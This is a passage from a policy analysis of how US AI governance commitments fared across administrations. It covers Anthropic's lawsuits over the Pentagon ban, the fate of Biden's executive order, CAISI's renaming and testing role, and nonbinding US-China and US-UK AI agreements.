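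On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Lawfare noted that he seemed to have dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act in favour of something more dramatic.

Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th, less than four weeks after the president's order, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction. The company had argued that the ban could cost it billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Lin's order (2026) restored the situation as of 27 February. It did not require the Defense Department to use Claude, and the department could still lawfully choose another supplier.

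Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and stretched a law about sabotage to cover a contract dispute. The official who wrote the department's risk assessment had weakened the government's case by emailing Anthropic, the day after the department completed the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a new contract.

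Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products. Judge Lin wrote that the company's "passing references" to procurement statutes did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his powers.

Anthropic also lost a parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, where it had challenged a second designation that the Defense Department issued under a different procurement statute (Anthropic, 2026). On 25 September a panel upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive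 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The injunction shows that an AI company will sue the US government over a national security order and can win quickly. It is weaker evidence that a lab would defeat a training cap. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and it would be hard to call a cap that applied equally to every lab retaliation. The lab would have to win mainly by arguing that the president lacked authority, and Anthropic lost on that ground. The lab's argument would be stronger than Anthropic's, though, because a president has wide discretion over what agencies buy but much less over what private companies make, which is the kind of issue on which Truman lost in *Youngstown*.

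### Why judges may still stay out

The government would reply that a cap agreed with China involves diplomacy and national security, and judges often accept such arguments. The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* without deciding who may end a treaty. An appeals court later refused to decide whether NAFTA should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, calling that a political question. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts ruled against the president even though he disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*).

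Whether a court will undo an executive commitment depends largely on what the plaintiff asks for. Goldwater wanted judges to stop a president from ending an alliance. The importers in *Learning Resources* asked whether a statute allowed the government to take their money, a kind of question judges routinely answer. A lab challenging a training cap would likewise ask whether any law allowed the government to stop its work. If the lab won, the court would probably block the domestic order without touching the agreement with China. The United States would then have a promise it could not carry out, as happened after *Medellín*.

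In 1953 an appeals court struck down an executive agreement meant to keep imported potatoes from being sold as food, reasoning that only Congress can regulate foreign commerce. But Congress had already set a different procedure for harmful food imports, and the Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether the agreement would have failed if Congress had been silent, as it has been so far on training caps.

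## What survived when presidents replaced each other's AI orders

A new president can revoke an executive commitment with a signature, while a lawsuit against one needs a plaintiff and usually takes months. On 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis of most of President Biden's AI policy. The handover came close to a natural experiment, because the technology, the companies and most of the officials were the same that evening as that morning. The parts of Biden's programme took several legal forms, so what happened to each part gives some idea of how an election affects that form. But the parts also differed in cost, popularity and purpose, and half a dozen cases are too few to separate those influences from legal form.

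### What the 2023 order contained

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of the order assigns tasks to agencies, but one part bound companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require them to tell the Commerce Department about any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found.

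The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write rules for how agencies use and buy AI. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on testing models and managing their risks. People often count the AI Safety Institute as part of the order, but The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that the government set it up separately.

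### What happened to each part

Revoking the order cancelled the president's instructions, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done in response. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that agencies had finished much of the work. Three days later, President Trump issued a second order. Section 5 (Federal Register, 2025) required senior aides to review every action agencies had taken under the old order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy.

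The duty to report training runs lapsed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so no separate regulation required companies to report once the earlier order was revoked. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and a later president could use it to restore the duty.

Biden's AI rules for federal agencies lasted about ten weeks after Trump took office. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* records that on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's two memoranda, on using and buying AI, with two new ones. These merged Biden's separate categories for AI that could affect people's rights and AI that could affect their safety into a single "high-impact" category. Agencies still had to test such systems before using them and assess their likely effects, but they lost a separate duty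 to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

OMB could not easily have dropped its AI guidance, because Congress had called for such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020. Similarly, President Trump first required agencies to publish lists of their AI systems in an order of December 2020, Biden left that order in force, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. These statutes did not stop the new administration from rewriting the content, but they kept the requirements in place.

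NIST also continued work on its AI risk management framework, which Congress had requested before Biden issued his order. The order that created a pilot program giving researchers computing power, data and models was revoked. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, expected staff to keep existing projects going, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 later backed a longer-lasting version of the pilot.

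An order that survives a new president's first day can still be revoked later. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, a law firm's alert, listed a days-old Biden order on AI infrastructure among the measures that President Trump had left in place. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued his own on building data centres.

| Part of Biden's AI policy | What it rested on | What happened after January 2025 |
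|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | Lapsed with the order |
| Rules for federal use and buying of AI | OMB memoranda, with statutes behind them | OMB rewrote them in April 2025 |
| NIST's risk framework | Statute | Continued |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Got a new name and mission in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with companies | Agreements between an agency and a company | Both sides renegotiated them, and more companies joined |
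| Limits on exporting AI chips | Commerce Department rule under a 2018 statute | Commerce dropped the rule in May 2025 |

### The chip-export rule

The most abrupt change for foreign governments came from a rule separate from Executive Order 14110, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies could sell advanced AI chips fairly freely to 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and ten members of the EU. They could sell almost none to countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. Most other countries faced a national cap, which a government could raise by agreeing to security terms with Washington.

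Partner governments started to plan around these groups at once. The European Commission objected to the treatment of the 17 EU members outside the favoured group, and Poland, one of them, lobbied for a change. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. President Trump was in the Gulf that week, making chip deals with individual governments. In July, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* set up a programme to promote American chips, models and other AI technology abroad.

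The rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act, which is about as strong a legal basis as an executive act can have. But Congress had let the Commerce Department decide which controls to impose, so the next administration could drop the rule as easily as the previous one had adopted it. Many countries welcomed the change because it freed them from the caps. The 18 favoured partners lost an advantage that they had held for four months but that had had almost no practical effect.

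### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable in early 2025. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported in February that the administration was including it in mass firings of probationary employees, recent hires with little job protection who made up most of the institute's staff. The government had not invited its staff to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

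By March the institute had escaped the threat from DOGE, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skill. It also revealed that Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute while DOGE threatened its future.

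Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, CAISI was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task quite unlike the institute's original work. Lutnick said people wanted to know whether someone had checked a model and found it safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

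Government testing of AI models continued under the Trump administration. The institute had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let the government evaluate models before and after their release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Companies may provide versions with some or all of the safeguards removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

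By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to a NIST figure repeated in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. More companies were taking part in the testing programme than when Biden left office.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. There is no sign that anyone cancelled the agreements, but foreign governments could no longer read the official account of what the US government and the labs had promised each other.

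### Testing that the public no longer sees

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director asking them to let CAISI publish again where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

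The halt was partial. In July NIST posted a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited that test in an August letter to Lutnick but complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this and publish evaluations where appropriate, so the administration seems to have let its own instruction lapse in about a year, with no election in between.

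CAISI's leadership was also unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April 2026, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director then became the center's acting head.

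The US center for AI safety still had no permanent head in November, when the Associated Press wrote that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). By then it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). The center still writes public guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft advice about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

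### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, saying it held back innovation, but soon wanted early access to new models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. By early May, officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

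President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. He called off the signing hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, attributes the decision to concerns raised by David Sacks, his former AI adviser. President Trump said at the time he feared the order would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

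The president signed a revised AI order in private on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days to review an advanced model before release, where the earlier version would have allowed up to 90. Little else seems to have changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. The part on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

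- **A classified test of cyber abilities.** Agencies must develop a secret process for measuring how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- **A voluntary framework for companies.** A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The government helps to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

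Commerce has only a consulting role in this part, through NIST's director, and the order never mentions CAISI. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. This only stops officials from citing that section as authority to license models. It does not forbid licensing under another law, and the president could delete that provision at any time. Under its closing provisions, nobody can enforce the order in court against the government.

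The clause was first tested ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Export law still gives a president no obvious way to cap a training run, but Commerce had shown it could take a finished model off the market at home and abroad.

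On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its claim that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is an inference, though a plausible one. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already warned, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), that companies could come to feel bound by the arrangements.

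### A framework completed in secret

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The order does not require publication, and the framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objected to the secrecy.

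The administration says it carried out this part of the order on time, but nobody outside the process can check how well. The cyber tests are classified. Companies decide whether to take part, and no public list shows which ones have or how many models the NSA has declared covered.

The work may already be moving to a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early October President Trump gave the task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report is due around the start of February 2027 and could lead to another order.

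### Why testing outlived the order

Legal form partly explains what survived. The parts backed by statute continued or came back in a new version. The AI Safety Institute did not depend on Executive Order 14110, so revoking the order did not close it. But Lutnick could have closed it himself, and he chose to keep it.

CAISI's staff were one reason. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and Transformer describes CAISI's testers as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. If the government had dismissed them, it would have struggled to hire them back when Mythos appeared. But their skill did not bring them much influence. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, but the results had little effect on the decision.

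The companies also wanted the center to continue. It gave them one office to deal with, access to government security expertise and a way to say that somebody had checked their models. They could also leave at any time. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the center. The reporting duty, by contrast, put a legal burden on the labs and gave them little in return, so they had no reason to defend it.

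Security probably mattered most after the first few months. Biden's officials had talked about safety and rights as well as security. The Trump administration dropped most of that language but kept the tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because politicians in both parties want those tests. Within ten weeks of CAISI being told to stop publishing, Budd and Khanna, who are from opposite parties, were both pressing for it to publish more. The June order also fits this explanation, because officials asked for early access after a new model frightened them, having shown no interest in such access a year earlier.

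CAISI's small budget explains less of its survival. Congress provides about $10 million a year, so cutting it would have saved little. Transformer puts the center's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a government technology loan. The center's British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI could survive on so little money, but it could not do everything its agreements allowed.

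### Whether it is still the same commitment

The US AI Safety Institute survived in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the promise it was set up to keep survived only in part. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as the institute's "core mission under a new name". Biden's policy, however, had promised safe, secure and transparent development. CAISI still works on security, but it publishes far less than the institute did, and part of its job is now to oppose foreign rules on American AI that its predecessor might have helped other governments write.

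Whether US AI commitments survived the change of president depended on what was promised. The commitment to test frontier models has survived, although the office responsible was renamed twice and lost two directors in four months. The commitment to tell the public what the tests found lasted until well into the new administration, then was ended by an instruction that required no new executive order. The requirement that companies report their largest training runs ended with the handover, and the voluntary access that partly replaced it came more than 16 months later.

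The office's survival still has some value for other governments, because a commitment is much easier to resume when the people who can carry it out are still in place. The British institute was able to run a joint test with CAISI in July 2026, a month after the White House told the center to stop publishing. But in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner for early access to models, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment.

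## AI agreements between governments, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

When the White House told CAISI, the American testing center, to stop publishing its results, no foreign government had a legal claim, because the United States had not made any of them a binding promise to publish. Almost every promise governments have made each other about AI since 2023 is also nonbinding, whether officials signed it as a memorandum or a Treasury secretary described it on television. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty that the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified.

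### The summit declarations

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together and meet again. The declaration did not require anyone to test a model or hold one back, which helps explain why both the United States and China could accept it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models.

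The Bletchley Declaration has no end date and no procedure for leaving, so no government has had to decide whether to stay in it. Its most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration and a statement of intent to link their safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not join the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies also pledged to set their own thresholds.

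The French summit in February 2025 was the deadline for the shared thresholds promised in Seoul, and it ended without them. No government had renounced the promise, but the French hosts were more interested in investment and public benefit than in severe risks.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Both countries had changed governments since Seoul, but only the American refusal looks like the result of an election, because Britain's Labour Party had campaigned in 2024 on binding rules for companies that build the most powerful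 models.

The United States and the United Kingdom could refuse to sign in Paris without repudiating what they had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Each summit produces a new text, so a government that has lost interest can drop out by not signing the next one, without giving notice or breaking anything it signed before.

### The institute network and the deal with Britain

The Seoul plan to link safety institutes did better than the plan for thresholds. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after President Trump won the election. Its members were nine countries and the EU, and the United States was the chair. They promised to cooperate on research and methods for testing models, and have since run several joint tests.

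The network survived the change of president much as CAISI did. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Its members are technical bodies that want to compare methods, and they can do so even if their leaders sign nothing.

The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 had more political backing but did not last as long. The two governments signed it as a memorandum of understanding during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and promised joint research programmes and closer work between CAISI and its British counterpart. The memorandum stated that it created no legal obligations. Its operation also depended on progress on a separate trade deal.

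In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal because American officials were unhappy with British positions on trade issues unrelated to AI, including food standards and a tax on digital services. The British government had no legal complaint, since the deal's text made cooperation on AI depend on trade talks. Seven months later CAISI and the British institute still ran their joint test of Kimi K3. They had signed their own memorandum in April 2024, and their work did not need the larger deal.

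### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, so the understanding was nonbinding, but each government included it in its own written account of the meeting, in closely matching language.

The Lima statement did not commit either country to changing its practice. American policy already required a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and no Chinese official had proposed giving that decision to a machine. In December 2024 Congress declared in the annual defence act that US policy is not to let AI weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A later president could abandon the Lima statement in a sentence, but the act would still be in force.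 Neither government appears to have disowned the statement.

The Lima statement included no way to check compliance, and outsiders cannot see inside either country's nuclear command system. The statement is useful mostly because its two texts match, which leaves little room to argue about what the leaders said.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The Biden administration also held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that Trump and Xi had agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold government talks on AI. Liu (2026) compared the two official accounts of that summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

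Trade negotiators from the United States and China took over the two countries' AI talks from the diplomats and science officials who had led the earlier round, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The trade teams had the advantage of already meeting often. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry counted a September meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

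President Trump seemed to want less than the dialogue and the incident channel that the White House announced late on the night of 25 September. On the morning of 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the summit's outcomes as China described them, with AI seventh of the eight. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese and American wording side by side, and the two are nearly the same. The similarity suggests that negotiators worked from a shared draft, although the governments published no joint text.

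Both accounts describe an agreement to establish an incident channel, so the channel was still a plan in September. Details of its staffing and alerts were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other's systems for an attack.

Washington and Moscow settled such details before they opened their Cold War hotline. Their June 1963 memorandum specified a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The two governments have upgraded the line several times, and it has lasted more than 60 years.

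China's record with crisis lines is less encouraging. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries resumed regular contact only after their presidents met that November. The AI channel could fail in the same way if one government stopped responding, even while both remained formally committed to it.

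The U.S.-China agreement's link to trade is another weakness. The leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months in September, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI will also be fighting over tariffs. In the British case, a trade dispute was enough to suspend an AI deal between close allies.

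### What the two governments said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, and called it one of the trip's main achievements. Neither government has included the agreement in a written statement.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the promise in different ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

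The three promises differ. The first covers every decision, including a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile that may leave the crew only seconds to react. The other two apply only to "major" actions, and the last only to their launch, so a general could satisfy it by approving an operation once and then letting software choose each target. "Involved" is equally vague and could describe an officer who examines the evidence or one who clicks through a list of recommendations.

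The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no agreement on military AI. It attributes to Xi alone the view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It uses "the two sides agreed" instead for a plan of action for the relationship as a whole.

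| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Human control, November | Bessent: the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions | Xi: the countries should keep AI under human control |
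| Military use of AI, November | Bessent: no major operation without a human | Not mentioned |

Bessent may be right despite China's silence. Xi may have agreed to the point at the meeting and preferred to keep it out of the official account, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military promise. The public evidence does not show which happened. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders set out contrasting approaches that day, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

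Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could still put the promise in writing.

### What an unwritten promise leaves to a successor

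A spoken promise can bind a country under international law. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to it. But a court would have to find that the speaker meant to bind the country, and nothing about the Shenzhen talks suggests that. There is also no obvious court to hear such a case, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

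A later president would therefore face a practical problem more than a legal one. The president could consult the American notes of the meeting, but China has its own notes, and the public has Bessent's interview. If the American and Chinese notes differ, even a president who wanted to keep the promise would not know exactly what had been promised. One who wanted to drop it could say that no such agreement existed, without having to withdraw from anything.

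The end of the Cuban missile crisis shows that an unfinished understanding can survive a change of president. In 1962 President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters in which the Soviet Union offered to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States offered not to invade the island, but they never completed a formal agreement, partly because Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors. In August 1970, two presidents later, a Soviet diplomat asked whether the understanding still held. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, found from the record that the two governments had never made the terms final, but President Richard Nixon confirmed the understanding anyway.

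Nixon could do so because he had letters to consult and neither government wanted another crisis over Cuba. The assurances about NATO that Secretary of State James Baker gave Mikhail Gorbachev in February 1990 fared much worse. Although both sides kept notes of the conversation, American and Russian officials have argued for decades over whether Baker made a promise and, if so, whether it covered eastern Europe or only East Germany.

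The Shenzhen promise has less in writing behind it than either of these. An administration that meant to keep it could order its own forces to follow it. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than a human in every decision. The department's dispute with Anthropic suggests that it resists limits written by others, and a sentence from a Treasury secretary is unlikely to change its procedures.

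### Which deals Congress must hear about

The Case-Zablocki Act is the main law that could force the executive to put these understandings on record. Since 2023 it has covered some nonbinding deals as well as binding ones. Each month the State Department must send Congress the text of new "qualifying non-binding instruments" and explain the president's legal authority for making them. It must also publish most of them on a roughly 120-day cycle.

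A deal qualifies if it is significant enough for US foreign policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department judges this by factors such as the deal's importance to relations with another country, any new risk it creates for the United States and how much public interest it attracts. A deal also qualifies if the chair or senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the department provided the diplomatic notes the next month.

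The law exempts nonbinding agreements made under military or intelligence powers, and it also has a gap for nonbinding agreements made orally. The executive must write down the substance of a binding oral agreement and report it, but the act has no such requirement for a nonbinding one. A court might read that difference as deliberate.

Applied to the AI agreements, these rules give uneven results:

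- **The September dialogue and incident channel** probably qualify. They matter to relations with China, and 17 senators had written to the president about AI talks that week. The State Department could object that two separate statements are not an "instrument", but the matching sentences point to an agreed text.
- **The Shenzhen promise** probably escapes. It seems to be oral and nonbinding, and the armed forces would have to carry it out, so the department could rely on both the gap and the exemption. A letter from a committee leader might not help, because the exemption removes military deals from the definition altogether.
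- **The planned memorandum between the two militaries** on crisis communication, which both governments announced in September, would almost certainly fall under the exemption even though it will be in writing.
- **The US–UK technology deal** fits the definition easily, and so do the summit declarations from Bletchley onwards if the department considers them significant enough.

The State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, so deals on military subjects are not always secret. This suggests that disclosure depends on whose authority the government relies on. The department cited only the president's constitutional power to conduct foreign affairs for that understanding, as it did for every other nonbinding instrument it had reported by July 2026.

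The department was due to tell Congress about September's agreements in October. The public may have to wait until late January 2027 or longer, because the department often misses its deadlines. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026) reports that Congress's audit office reviewed 311 unclassified agreements and nonbinding instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third had reached Congress late, and one took almost five months. The department missed its publication deadline about half the time. The exemption may keep far more agreements from view than the delays do, since the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit by three legal scholars.

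Courts may be willing to enforce the publication rule. The publisher of Lawfare sued the State Department for failing to post agreements on time, and on 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge found that a publisher suffers a real injury when it is denied documents that the law makes public. Someone might therefore be able to sue for a copy of what a president agreed to on the AI incident channel, though probably no one would have standing to make the president keep the channel open.

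### Whether to seek a signed agreement

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi began talks in Washington, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked the president to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails for frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reproduces much of their letter. They wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They did not say what legal form the agreement should take or how the verification would work.

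The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the May summit, makes the opposite case. The free-market think tank supported a dialogue and a crisis channel but warned against signing anything enforceable, because it argued that a formal limit restrains those who obey it and gives an advantage to those who leave or cheat.

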